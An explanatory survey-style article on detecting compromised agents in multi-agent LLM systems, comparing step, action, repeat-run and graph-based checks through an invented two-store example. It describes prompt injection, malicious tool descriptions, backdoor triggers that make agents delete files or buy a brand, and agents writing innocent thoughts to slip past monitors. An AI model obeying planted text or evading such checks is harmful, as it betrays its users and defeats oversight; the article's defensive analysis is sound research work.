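# The limits of consistency checks for detecting compromised agents in multi-agent LLM systems

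## Agents, tool results and the ways an agent can be compromised

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) share a task. One model might look up information, another draw conclusions from it, and a third review those conclusions. These systems read emails and web pages, query databases and run code, which gives an attacker many places to interfere. To detect when a model is no longer acting on their behalf, the people who run these systems can use consistency checks, which look for disagreement within one model's record of its work, between several models, or between a model's present and past behaviour. These checks can catch a model that behaves abnormally, but they have more trouble with one that behaves normally and reasons soundly from false data, because its work may show none of these disagreements.

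### How an agent calls a tool

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a fuller definition: an agent takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment by using external tools or communicating with other agents.

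A language model can't query a database by itself. It produces text that another program has to act on. A tool is a function that this program offers to the model, along with a description of what the function does and what inputs it needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The developer's application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and inputs. The application runs the function, then sends the model a second request that includes the output. Finally, the model writes its answer or makes more calls. In the guide's example, a user wants to know the weather in Paris. The model calls get_weather with Paris as the location, the application returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C, and the model tells the user that it is 25 degrees.

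The model doesn't contact the weather service directly. It sees only the tool result that the application returns. The result should carry a reference number so the model can tell which call it answers, but the number doesn't show whether the answer is true. If a faulty program between the service and the model changed 25 to 5, the model would receive a well-formed result containing 5. Chu observes that tool outputs typically enter an agent's context (the text the model works from) without any label showing how much the agent should trust them.

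Agents hand work to one another in much the same way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how agents in its coding product, Claude Code, pass parts of a task to subagents, which are other copies of Claude working in parallel. The agent in charge, or orchestrator, writes instructions for a subagent, and the subagent's answer comes back as text. In its published guidance on how Claude should behave, Anthropic groups that answer with tool results and shared documents as "conversational inputs", which Claude should weigh as information. Chu adds that agents tend to trust their peers according to role, so they are unlikely to question a figure from the agent whose job is to fetch figures.

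### What a transcript records

Most checks on agents work from the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading* calls much the same log a "trace".

Anthropic's article also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A similar gap at the input matters more for what follows, since a transcript contains what the tool returned but not what it should have returned.

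In the experiments in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a small program called a proxy sits between an agent and its tools. The proxy runs the real tool, edits the reply, and passes only the edited version to the agent, leaving the underlying data unchanged. It logs both versions so the researchers can compare them afterwards. An operator who has only the agent's transcript can't make that comparison, because the transcript contains only the edited reply.

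### An invented example: two stores

Suppose a retail chain owns two stores, and last year store A had revenue of 300,000 and store B had 450,000. A query agent asks a database tool for each store's revenue. The tool returns the right amounts with the labels swapped, so that A has 450,000 and B has 300,000. The query agent passes these figures to an analyst agent, whose job is to recommend closing the store with the lower revenue. The analyst recommends closing B. A reviewer agent reads the analyst's reasoning, confirms that 300,000 is less than 450,000 and that the recommendation follows, and approves it, so the chain closes the store with the higher revenue.

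No one in this example reasons badly. The two figures still add up to 750,000, so even someone who checks their sum against the chain's overall revenue will find nothing wrong.

The stores and the three agents are made up, but the error closely resembles the one Tao and Yin use to introduce their paper. In their example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is store B with $450,000, but the proxy swaps the labels so that the agent reads store A with $450,000. They point out that checking whether the amount is positive or in a reasonable range doesn't help, because the amount is real. The agent needs evidence that connects the amount to the right store. Tao and Yin call this kind of tampering silent tool poisoning. It is silent when the altered result keeps the expected format, is marked as successful, and is relevant enough to support a plausible answer.

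### Goal, reasoning and evidence

People use "compromised" for agents with quite different problems. It is more useful to check separately whether an agent's goal has changed, whether its reasoning has gone wrong, and whether its evidence is false.

| | Goal | Reasoning | Evidence | Where an alarm should point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile agent | Harmful from the outset | Often sound, in service of the harmful goal | May be true | The agent |
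| Hijacked agent | Changes mid-task, when the agent obeys planted text | Often sound, in service of the new goal | May be true | The message or tool result that carried the text |
| Misinformed agent | Unchanged | Sound | False | The tool, or the message that brought the falsehood |

The recommendation to close store B could come from any of these agents. If the analyst is hostile, the database tool works and the figures are true, but the analyst recommends closing B because someone has rewritten its standing instructions to that effect. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. Chu's survey covers backdoors, where an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the model during training and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Standard safety training does not remove such triggers, according to research by Hubinger and colleagues that Chu cites, so a hostile agent may have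 behaved well for a long time. Some backdoors target the model's reasoning more than its goal. One benchmark in the survey covers eight backdoor strategies, including hijacking a model's written chain of thought.

Now suppose the analyst starts out working honestly for the chain and the figures are true, but a comments field in store B's record contains an instruction for any AI reading it to recommend closure. If the analyst obeys, an attacker has hijacked it. This technique is called prompt injection. The attacker places text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text reaches the agent through an email, a web page or a tool result. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, explain the technique's success by what they call attribution confusion. The user's request to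 summarise an inbox and an instruction in a malicious email to forward all files arrive in the same context, and the model can't reliably tell which comes from someone entitled to give orders.

OpenAI's Chain of Command gives every instruction a level of authority and lists OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should treat instructions inside a conversational input as information and need not obey them. A hijacked agent has therefore broken a rule that its makers tried to teach it.

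The misinformed analyst hasn't broken any such rule. The same guidance from Anthropic allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless clear evidence shows the tool is faulty, and an analyst that accepts revenue figures from a company database is doing roughly the same thing. Tao and Yin likewise distinguish their experiments from prompt injection, because the altered result contains no instruction and the agent's objective stays the same.

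This is a reason for some caution about one of Chu's central claims. Chu argues that every attack in the survey that works through tool use has a single root cause, "principal trust inversion", in which agents treat what the environment returns as authoritative when they ought to rank the environment below developers, operators and users. That describes hijacking well but fits the misinformed agent less well, because the ranking settles who may give orders, and a source with no right to give orders may still be the best source of facts. The chain's database has no authority over what the analyst recommends, but it is the obvious place to look up store B's earnings. An agent that ranked its principals perfectly would still rely on the database's false figure and recommend closing the wrong store.

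### Cases that strain the division

A tool can return wrong results without any attack, for example when a programmer's mistake in the database query attaches each amount to the wrong store. Tao and Yin mention similar everyday errors, such as a rate with the wrong denominator or a data dictionary that gives an outdated meaning for a column. The analyst is as misinformed as it would be after an attack, and its transcript would be identical. An alarm should therefore point to the tool, and whoever inspects the tool can determine whether the fault was deliberate. An alarm that points to the analyst would do damage, because the operator would replace it with a new analyst that would read the same swapped labels and recommend closing the same store.

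An agent can also go wrong earlier, when it picks a tool. *MindGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting agents from malicious tool descriptions, takes its test cases from the MCPTox benchmark. Each test places one malicious tool at a random position among legitimate ones. The attack succeeds when the agent calls a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action that the malicious tool specifies. According to OpenAI's guide, the software inserts tool definitions into the system message, where developers normally put their own instructions, which may explain why a description can have this much influence. An agent that follows the malicious description has been hijacked, even though the planted text was in a list of tools and not in a tool result. The alarm should point to the malicious description and not to the tool that performed the harmful action, because that tool worked as intended.

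In a milder version, the description contains no order, just a false claim that the tool holds the company's most current revenue data, and the query agent picks the tool for that reason. The agent still has its original goal and its choice is sensible given what it read, so it is misinformed, this time about the tools rather than the stores. The alarm should point to the tool whose description is false. The two versions can be hard to tell apart. "Always use this tool for revenue" could be a command or advice, and it's hard to say which until one sees what the agent does with it.

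An agent can also pass on a falsehood that it received from another agent. The analyst in the store example does this, because it never saw the database and took its figures from the query agent. An alarm that points to the message between the two agents is correct, but someone still has to trace the falsehood to its source. If the query agent copied the tool's output faithfully, the source is the tool. If the query agent is hostile and made the figures up, the source is the query agent, and replacing the database will not fix the problem. The analyst's own transcript looks the same in both cases. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that draws a related distinction between attacking agents and the "infected" agents they mislead.

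The direction in which a message travels also matters. Under Anthropic's guidance, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its subagents, so they are supposed to follow its instructions. If an attacker hijacks the orchestrator and it then gives a subagent a harmful task, the subagent has bad instructions from a legitimate source. Read literally, the table classifies that subagent as hostile. It seems fairer to call it a working agent with a compromised orchestrator, and the alarm should point to the text that hijacked the orchestrator.

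Qu and colleagues describe a case that is hard to classify. An agent reviews a scientific paper containing a planted line to the effect that the paper is "widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in this field," and gives it an overly favourable score. This isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because no one has told the reviewer to do anything, and its goal is still to review the paper. The planted line may well be false, which makes the reviewer look misinformed, but its evidence about the paper's actual merits hasn't changed, and its mistake was to give a boast too much weight.

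Qu and colleagues have a formal condition for this, which they call judgment integrity. Write *q* for the user's request, *d* for the material that the agent has to read, and *J(q, d)* for the decision it reaches. Let *δ* be planted content that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Then the agent's decision should be the same with the planted content as without it:

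*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

The swayed reviewer fails this condition: if one deletes the boast and reruns the review, the score drops. The condition doesn't apply to the misinformed analyst, because swapping the labels changes the answer that a correct reasoner would draw from the data. The better the analyst reasons, the more likely it is to recommend the wrong closure. The swayed reviewer therefore belongs in a separate category, because its reasoning is distorted while its goal is intact. An alarm in this case should identify both the planted sentence, which someone should remove, and the reviewer, which should have ignored it and may be swayed by the next one.

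Even this boundary depends on how the planted line is worded. If the line had claimed that three independent laboratories replicated the paper's results, a careful human reviewer would give that claim some weight. An agent that does the same when the claim is false has reasoned acceptably from false evidence, so in this case it is misinformed.

Defences against hijacking don't fully resolve either case. According to Qu and colleagues, one system, CaMeL, fully enforces limits on where data may flow and the rule that only the user's instructions drive the agent's actions. It works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so text inside a document can't alter the plan. But the reviewer still has to read the paper to judge it, so the paper's text can still influence the judgment. CaMeL also assumes that the tools do what they are supposed to do, as do most of the defences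 for general-purpose agents that Qu and colleagues examined.

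## Checks on one agent's reasoning and actions

An operator with one agent's transcript can look for three kinds of inconsistency. The agent's reasoning may contain a step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. Its actions may not fit its reasoning or the user's request. If the agent does the same task again, it may behave differently. Researchers have built automatic checks for all three, and each catches some hostile or hijacked agents.

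### Whether each step follows from the last

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A step check tests whether each statement in this text follows from the earlier ones and from the agent's source material. Another language model can do the testing, but Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LogicTrack* that such judges are prone to inconsistent verdicts. Their system translates each statement into a formula and passes it to a solver, a program that can prove whether one formula follows from others.

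Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use a solver too. Write *F* for the formula of the current step and *K* for everything the check has accepted so far. The symbol ⊨ means "logically entails" and ¬ means "not". There are three possible results:

- *K ⊨ F*. The step follows, so the check accepts it and adds it to *K*.
- *K ⊨ ¬F*. The step contradicts something the check has already accepted, which raises an alarm.
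- Neither holds. A language model then looks for a missing premise *P* in the question, the source documents or common sense. If *P* is compatible with *K*, and the two together entail *F*, the check accepts both. Otherwise it flags the step as ungrounded.

A step that the system can't translate into logic also raises an alarm.

In one of their examples, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 and that anyone 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, so Charlie qualifies. The claim about his age follows once the system adds the commonsense premise that nobody is older than the current year minus their birth year. The rule follows from a broader one in the source document, which covers children under 21. Without that document, the check would flag the rule as ungrounded.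 If the model had concluded that Charlie doesn't qualify, the check would have flagged a contradiction.

A valid argument can start from a false premise, such as that the sky is purple, so Feng and colleagues have another language model judge the premises. When a premise comes from a document, this model checks whether the document supports it but does not check whether the document is true. *SAFE* (2026), another step-checking system, has the same limitation. Its prompt has a model verify that a fact is "explicitly present in the referenced Passage".

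A step check raises an alarm when the system can't verify a step, even if the step is correct. Feng and colleagues tested reasoning chains on a set of tax-law questions, and only 15.2% passed. Of those, 87% ended in the right answer. But the model answered 80% of all the questions correctly, so roughly four in five of the chains that failed the check had also reached the right answer.

Hu and colleagues run their check while the model is still reasoning. When a step scores too low, the model rewrites it using feedback on what failed. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54% to 80%. However, their setup counts a conclusion as true if the premises given with the question entail it, false if they entail its opposite, and undetermined otherwise. This is a reasonable way to score a logic puzzle, but applied to the two stores, it would score the recommendation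 to close store B as correct.

The hostile analyst has true figures but is trying to get B closed. If it writes that B earned less, a step check should raise an alarm because the claim contradicts the figures. The check should also raise an alarm if the analyst writes that B is about to lose its lease, because nothing in its sources supports that. The check does worse if the analyst writes openly that its standing instructions tell it to recommend closing B. The recommendation follows from those instructions, and the problem is the goal, which a step check doesn't test.

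### Whether the actions match the reasoning and the request

An action check also uses the user's request. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a two-level action check for agents with a planted backdoor.

At the execution level, ReAgent compares each action with the thought the agent wrote just before it. For example, a user might ask an agent to find every occurrence of "error" in a text file. If the agent writes that it needs to locate the file but then runs a command that deletes text files, ReAgent raises an alarm because the command doesn't match the thought.

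At the planning level, ReAgent runs its check after the agent has finished. It gives the agent's model the full sequence of thoughts, without the user's instruction, and prompts it to infer the instruction. The model then compares this reconstruction with the real instruction. If the agent's thoughts included a plan to delete files that the user never asked for, the reconstruction will include deleting files and won't match the real instruction.

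The two levels of checking are hard to evade together because a backdoor that affects only the agent's actions makes them inconsistent with its thoughts, while one that affects both shows up in the reconstructed instruction. ReAgent uses the compromised model itself to make these comparisons. This relies on Li and colleagues' assumption that a backdoored model keeps its general abilities when it isn't carrying out the attack.

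The tests of ReAgent used agents trained on data in which half the examples were poisoned, and covered three tasks. In the operating-system task, the string ".txt" made the agent issue a command to delete text files. In the database task, "update" made it delete rows. In the shopping task, "sneaker" made it buy Adidas. In the table, the first number is the percentage of attacks that evaded ReAgent and the second is the percentage of harmless behaviour that it flagged.

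| Task and where the backdoor shows | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, thoughts and actions | 4 / 8 | 6 / 7 | 10 / 6 |
| Database, actions only | 2 / 10 | 14 / 5 | 33 / 8 |
| Operating system, thoughts and actions | 24 / 5 | 30 / 4 | 28 / 4 |
| Operating system, actions only | 44 / 5 | 47 / 6 | 24 / 3 |
| Shopping, thoughts and actions | 12 / 17 | 16 / 24 | 37 / 16 |
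| Shopping, actions only | 10 / 12 | 21 / 17 | 48 / 22 |

Fewer than one in ten attacks got through in some cases and nearly half in others. These models are old. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better on the operating-system task, where 12% of attacks got through and ReAgent flagged 6% of harmless behaviour. Many false alarms came from trivial differences in wording. For example, the model sometimes treated "within my price range" in the reconstruction as a different instruction from the user's "below $40.00".

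Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shopping attack exposes a limit. A user who asks for sneakers and gets Adidas sneakers has received what they asked for, even though a clean agent would have compared brands. ReAgent can detect if "Adidas" appears in the reconstructed instruction, but the action is within the request. Much the same is true of an analyst who recommends closing the wrong store, because the user asked for a recommendation to close a store.

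Relying on written thoughts is also a problem because they may leave out what actually influenced the agent. Li and colleagues' actions-only attacks do this deliberately, by having the agent write an innocent thought and then do something harmful. ReAgent can catch such an attack when the action clearly differs from the thought, as when the agent writes about searching files and then deletes them. A hidden influence that only tipped a close judgment would be much harder to catch, because the agent could write a plausible argument for either choice.

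AlignmentCheck, an action check that Meta released in 2025, mainly targets hijacked agents. It uses a separate language model to compare an agent's whole sequence of actions with the user's stated objective (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). In the paper's example, a user asks for a beach holiday and the agent reads a travel site containing a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an attacker. If the agent starts summarising the chat, AlignmentCheck should flag this as unrelated to planning a trip and stop it before anything leaves the system.

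In Meta's own tests of goal hijacking, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 4%. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran it on stored transcripts from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks, in which an attacker had planted instructions in the tool results. AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% without a defence to 2.9%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, which works out to false alarms on about one in ten runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

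Chennabasappa and colleagues list "misleading tool output" among the problems an AlignmentCheck alarm may indicate. But the attack in their AgentDojo test was a planted instruction, and they gave AlignmentCheck only the agent's own messages, without the tool results. The test therefore shows that AlignmentCheck can detect an agent that has departed from its task, but it provides little evidence about whether the check can detect an agent that keeps doing the right task with the wrong numbers.

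*guardscope* (2026) still lists AlignmentCheck among current guardrails. Other companies have built action checks that receive even less of the agent's evidence. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google Chrome's User Alignment Critic can veto any proposed action that doesn't serve the user's goal, but it receives only a description of the action and none of the raw web content. Anthropic's classifier for Claude's tool calls receives the user's messages and the calls themselves, but not Claude's own messages or the tool results. These checks increasingly replace a human reviewer. One reason, given in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, is that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, which suggests that many have stopped reading them closely.

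Hiding tool results from the model that performs the check is a sensible defense against prompt injection, because a malicious web page can't hijack a model that never reads it. But without those results, the model can't assess whether an action fits the evidence.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) mainly addresses honest mistakes, such as an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. Its system, ProvenanceGuard, examines each tool call before it runs. It checks that the tool suits the task, that every value in the call can be traced to something in the agent's context, and that the agent hasn't picked one of several possible readings of a vague request. ProvenanceGuard cut the error rate on misaligned actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another, compared with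 a language model that simply judged each action.

Provenance usually means the full history of a piece of data, but She et al. trace it only within the agent's context, where they count the outputs of earlier tool calls as evidence. Their check flags a value that the agent invented because it has no source, but misses a fabricated value returned by a tool because the tool's output counts as its source.

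Action checks work best when the attacker's goal is far from the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a cooking assistant that suggests recipes, as its user asked, but also switches on the microphone to record the room. The recording is easy to identify as out of place. The hijacked analyst, by contrast, obeys the comment planted in store B's record. If it writes that it is following the comment, ReAgent or AlignmentCheck could detect this. But Chrome's critic, if used here, would receive only a recommendation to close a store, which is roughly what the user asked for.

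### Whether repeated runs agree

In a repeat-run check, the operator gives the same agent the same task several times and compares the results. The check needs no access to the agent's reasoning. If the runs disagree, something other than the task is affecting the answer, and if the task has only one right answer, at least one run must be wrong.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested how well this predicts failure. The agents had to answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Each question came with two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors. The agents could search the titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Mehta ran four models ten times on every question, for a total of 8,000 runs. The randomness setting was high enough that a model could take different routes.

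One measure was the number of different action sequences across the ten runs. Another was how widely the answers varied. For a task *x* and *k* runs, Mehta also defines an agreement score, which is just the share of runs that gave the most common answer:

*s(x) = (number of runs giving the most common answer) / k*

Accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model, on tasks with at most two different action sequences, and 41–65% on tasks with four or more. Inconsistency is therefore a warning sign, but its strength varies a lot by model. Mehta measures this strength with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen task the agent got wrong as more suspicious than a randomly chosen task it got right, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

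Gemini 3 Pro had the highest AUROC, at 0.775, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 0.714 and GPT-5 at 0.688. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.619, although it was the most accurate and most consistent of the four. In a separate comparison using 100 of the questions and five runs each, Claude scored 0.651, which was better than the 0.522 from asking it how confident it was.

An AUROC of 0.62 is of little practical use. With Mehta's best reported alarm rule for Claude, the check caught 63.6% of failures, but only 23.9% of its alarms were real failures. Claude was wrong about 18.5% of the time overall, so a flagged answer was only about five percentage points more likely to be wrong than average. Even this difference may mostly reflect how hard the questions were. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between consistency and correctness for Claude was 0.01. Mehta attributes this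 to Claude being consistently right on most tasks, which leaves little variation to measure.

More troubling, 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path and that it tends to repeat each time. If better models are also more consistent, as Claude was here, it may be harder to find their remaining errors by rerunning the models, but four models are too few to establish that.

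Mehta studied ordinary failures, not compromised agents. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on compromised agents in experiments comparing ReAgent with SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples several responses from a model and checks whether they agree. Across three tasks and three models, between 52% and 94% of backdoor attacks got past SelfCheckGPT, except with GPT-4o on the operating-system task, where 23% did. A likely reason for the high rates is that a backdoor triggered by the word "update" will tend to fire on every sample, so the samples agree.

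Repeated runs should be more useful against an attack that works only some of the time. If the comment in store B's record persuades the analyst in four runs out of ten, the recommendations will be split between A and B, and the operator will know that something is wrong. Comparing the runs won't reveal the attack if the comment persuades the analyst every time, because the recommendations will all agree.

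### The swapped labels under all three checks

The misinformed analyst reads 300,000 for store B because the database tool swapped the labels, so it recommends closing that store.

The step check starts with the two figures and the user's rule. The solver can prove from these that B's revenue is lower and that B is the store to close. If a judge checks the premises, it will find both figures in the tool result. The check flags nothing because there is no contradiction or ungrounded step. If the analyst had recommended closing A, which is the right answer, the solver would have reported a contradiction.

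The solver finds no conflict here only because the transcript contains nothing else about the stores. If it also contained an annual report that listed B as the larger store, the solver could detect the conflict between the two sources. Some systems also check for conflicts with sources outside the transcript. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one that combines logical validation with external fact-checking. In the retail chain example, external fact-checking would help only if the fact-checker had another source for the two stores' revenue.

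The action check also fails. In its thoughts, the analyst plans to compare the revenues and recommend closing the store with less revenue, and it does exactly that. An instruction reconstructed from those thoughts would closely match the user's request. AlignmentCheck would classify the agent as working on its assigned task. ProvenanceGuard would trace the choice of B to the figure of 300,000 in the tool result and accept that choice. The checks from Google and Anthropic would not receive the figure as input.

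Rerunning the analyst ten times should produce ten recommendations to close B, giving the highest possible agreement score of 1. Mehta suggests answering only when three runs agree, which raised Claude's accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8% on the tasks it still answered. Under that rule, the recommendation to close B would go straight to the user. Rerunning the query agent as well would help only if the tool's mistake were intermittent, because otherwise the tool would swap the labels each time. Mehta's runs had the same weakness by design, since they all searched the same fixed set of texts.

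One of the checks might flag the analyst by accident. ReAgent flagged 5% or 6% of runs by clean agents on the operating-system task, depending on the model, and it would presumably flag misinformed agents at a similar rate. But the alarm would concern the analyst's wording or its plan. An operator who investigated would find that the analyst had done what the user asked, and would probably dismiss the alarm and close store B.

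## Checks that compare agents with one another

The misinformed analyst passes every check on its own transcript because nothing in that transcript conflicts with the false figure. But an agent that looks normal by itself may stand out when its transcript is compared with the other agents' transcripts. Researchers have tried two main ways of making this comparison. One is to turn the agents' messages into a graph and train a model to pick out suspicious agents. The other is to ask language models, including the agents themselves, to read the log of a session and name the agent at fault.

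### Agents as points in a graph

A graph is a set of points with lines between them. Here each point is an agent, and lines run from each agent to the agents that receive its messages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, use such a graph to look for attackers after every round of discussion. Their system works in four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each agent's words so far into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the messages that passed along each line.
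2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using those messages and the vectors of the agents that sent them. After a few updates, the vector reflects both what the agent said and what it heard.
3. A classifier turns the updated vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
4. The system cuts the lines leading out of any agent it flags, so nobody hears from that agent in the next round.

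Write *h_i* for agent *i*'s vector and *e_ij* for the messages between agents *i* and *j*. The second step is then

*h_i ← COMB(h_i, AGGR{ψ(h_j, e_ij)})*

where *j* runs over the agents that send messages to *i*. The function *ψ* merges a neighbour's vector with the messages, AGGR pools the results, and COMB mixes the pool into the agent's own vector. The probability in the third step is *p_i = σ(f(h_i))*, where *f* gives the agent a score and *σ* squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1.

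Wang and colleagues trained the network and the classifier on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. G-Safeguard therefore flags agents whose words, given what the others are saying, resemble those of attackers in the training data, rather than simply flagging whichever agent disagrees with its neighbours. It works only from what the agents say to one another, so in the store example it would receive the query agent's message that store B earned 300,000, but not the database's reply.

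### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard against three kinds of attack. The attacks' names can be misleading, so it is more important to look at the input the attacking agents received.

In the prompt injection tests, the agents answer multiple-choice or maths questions together. On the multiple-choice questions, the attackers receive an answer described as definitely right, with instructions to persuade the other agents by giving reasons while hiding where the answer came from. On the maths questions, the attackers must contradict the other agents even when those agents are correct.

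The tool attack uses InjecAgent, a set of tool results that contain hidden instructions. An attacking agent extracts the instruction from one of these results and passes it to the other agents. Any agent that follows the instruction has been hijacked. The test therefore concerns planted instructions, although its name suggests a tool that returns wrong data.

The memory attack comes closer to the misinformed analyst. Wang and colleagues put false passages from the PoisonRAG dataset into some agents' context. These agents' instructions describe them as useful assistants and ask them to answer the question from those passages, then convince the other agents. The instructions don't mention deception. Apart from the request to persuade, such an agent is honestly answering a question from false evidence.

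The table covers groups whose agents are connected at random. It shows the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly after three rounds of discussion, first without G-Safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Prompt injection, commonsense questions | Prompt injection, academic questions | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 / 29 | 39 / 20 | 26 / 3 | 15 / 11 |
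| GPT-4o | 44 / 22 | 29 / 9 | 3 / 4 | 16 / 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54 / 37 | 51 / 15 | 65 / 53 | 45 / 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41 / 27 | 49 / 23 | 18 / 24 | 42 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76 / 32 | 46 / 5 | 50 / 27 | 31 / 12 |

These percentages include ordinary mistakes. About 29% of the GPT-4o-mini agents were already wrong on the commonsense questions before exchanging any messages, so a final figure of 29% means the attackers had almost no effect. G-Safeguard therefore works well against hostile agents. It also works in larger groups. After training on groups of eight agents, it reduced the figure from 51% to 12% in a group of 65. On the maths questions, most models did about as well with attackers present as they had at the start, so there was little to defend against. One likely reason is that an agent can redo a sum for itself.

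The tool attack shows how much agents trust their peers, because instructions that GPT-4o-mini had mostly ignored became much more effective once another agent repeated them. Wang and colleagues built the attack from InjecAgent cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini. When the agents formed a chain, 3% of the GPT-4o-mini agents misbehaved before the discussion, and 37% did after three rounds.

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard made the tool attack worse in all four arrangements of agents that Wang and colleagues tried. The share of misbehaving agents rose from 21% to 29% in a chain, from 26% to 29% in a tree, from 17% to 25% in a star, and from 18% to 24% in a random graph. In the undefended chain, the share reached 21% after one round and stayed there, while with G-Safeguard it climbed from 23% to 27% to 29% over successive rounds. This may be because the classifier, trained on GPT-4o-mini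 conversations, cut off some honest Claude agents, so the others heard proportionally more from the attackers. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that adding such a check is harmless.

The memory column is the most relevant to misinformed agents. With Llama, the share of wrong agents rose from 11% before the discussion to 45% without the defence and 17% with it. With GPT-4o, it rose from 7% to 16% without the defence and 12% with it, so about half of the increase remained. Comparing agents can therefore catch some agents that are wrong only because their evidence is false.

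It is less clear what made the misled agents detectable. The honest agents had no false passages, so they answered from their own knowledge and often disagreed with the misled ones. The misled agents were also instructed to answer from their passages and convince everyone else. A classifier could learn to detect persuasion, or references to passages that no other agent had, without detecting falsehood. A cleaner test would give the honest agents true passages and the same instruction to persuade, so that the two groups differed only in whether their evidence was true.

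### Distance from the average

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks, which an operator may not have. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces XG-Guard, which trains only on conversations without attackers. XG-Guard also comes much closer than G-Safeguard to directly searching for an agent that differs from the others.

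XG-Guard computes a vector for each agent, takes the average of all these vectors as the theme of the conversation, and scores each agent by its distance from the theme:

*p = (h_1 + … + h_N) / N*

*s_i = distance(h_i, p)*

It does this once for whole responses and once for individual words or parts of words, because an attacker may hide a short instruction inside an otherwise ordinary message. It then combines the two scores and labels the three highest-scoring agents as attackers.

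XG-Guard did nearly as well as G-Safeguard without labels. Its AUROC (1 is perfect) was between 0.87 and 0.91 for prompt injection on commonsense questions and about 0.99 for the PoisonRAG memory attack. But XG-Guard always flags three agents. *SAIGuard*, a later paper by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that the usual set-up in this line of work has eight agents, three of them attackers, so the number of flags matches the number of attackers. In a conversation with no attackers, XG-Guard would flag three honest agents.

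The word-level scores show which words made an agent look suspicious. In the examples from Pan and colleagues, these words include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". The first is an attempt to pressure the other agents and the second is a planted instruction, so either would be suspicious even if every fact around it were true. A query agent can report two revenue figures without using such phrases, whether or not it labels the figures correctly.

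Comparing agents with their average can also fail when half or more of them are misled. Suppose all the honest agents have the same vector *u*, all the misled agents have the same vector *v*, and a fraction *f* of the agents are misled. The average is then *(1 − f)u + fv*. In straight-line distance, each misled agent lies *(1 − f)|u − v|* from the average and each honest agent lies *f|u − v|* from it. If three of eight agents are misled, these distances are five-eighths and three-eighths of *|u − v|*, so the misled agents stand out. If five are misled, the honest agents stand out instead. If all eight are misled, every distance is zero and no agent stands out.

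Pan and colleagues state that this assumes most agents in the conversation are benign. All three agents in the store example are benign in that sense, but they all work from the swapped figures because they have no others. Their vectors would still differ a little, since a reviewer writes differently from an analyst. If the operator let XG-Guard flag just one agent, it would flag the one with the most unusual wording or role.

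### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and XG-Guard respond after an agent has sent a message. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Cutting an agent off also can't undo a leaked password. Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to test messages before the recipient reads them.

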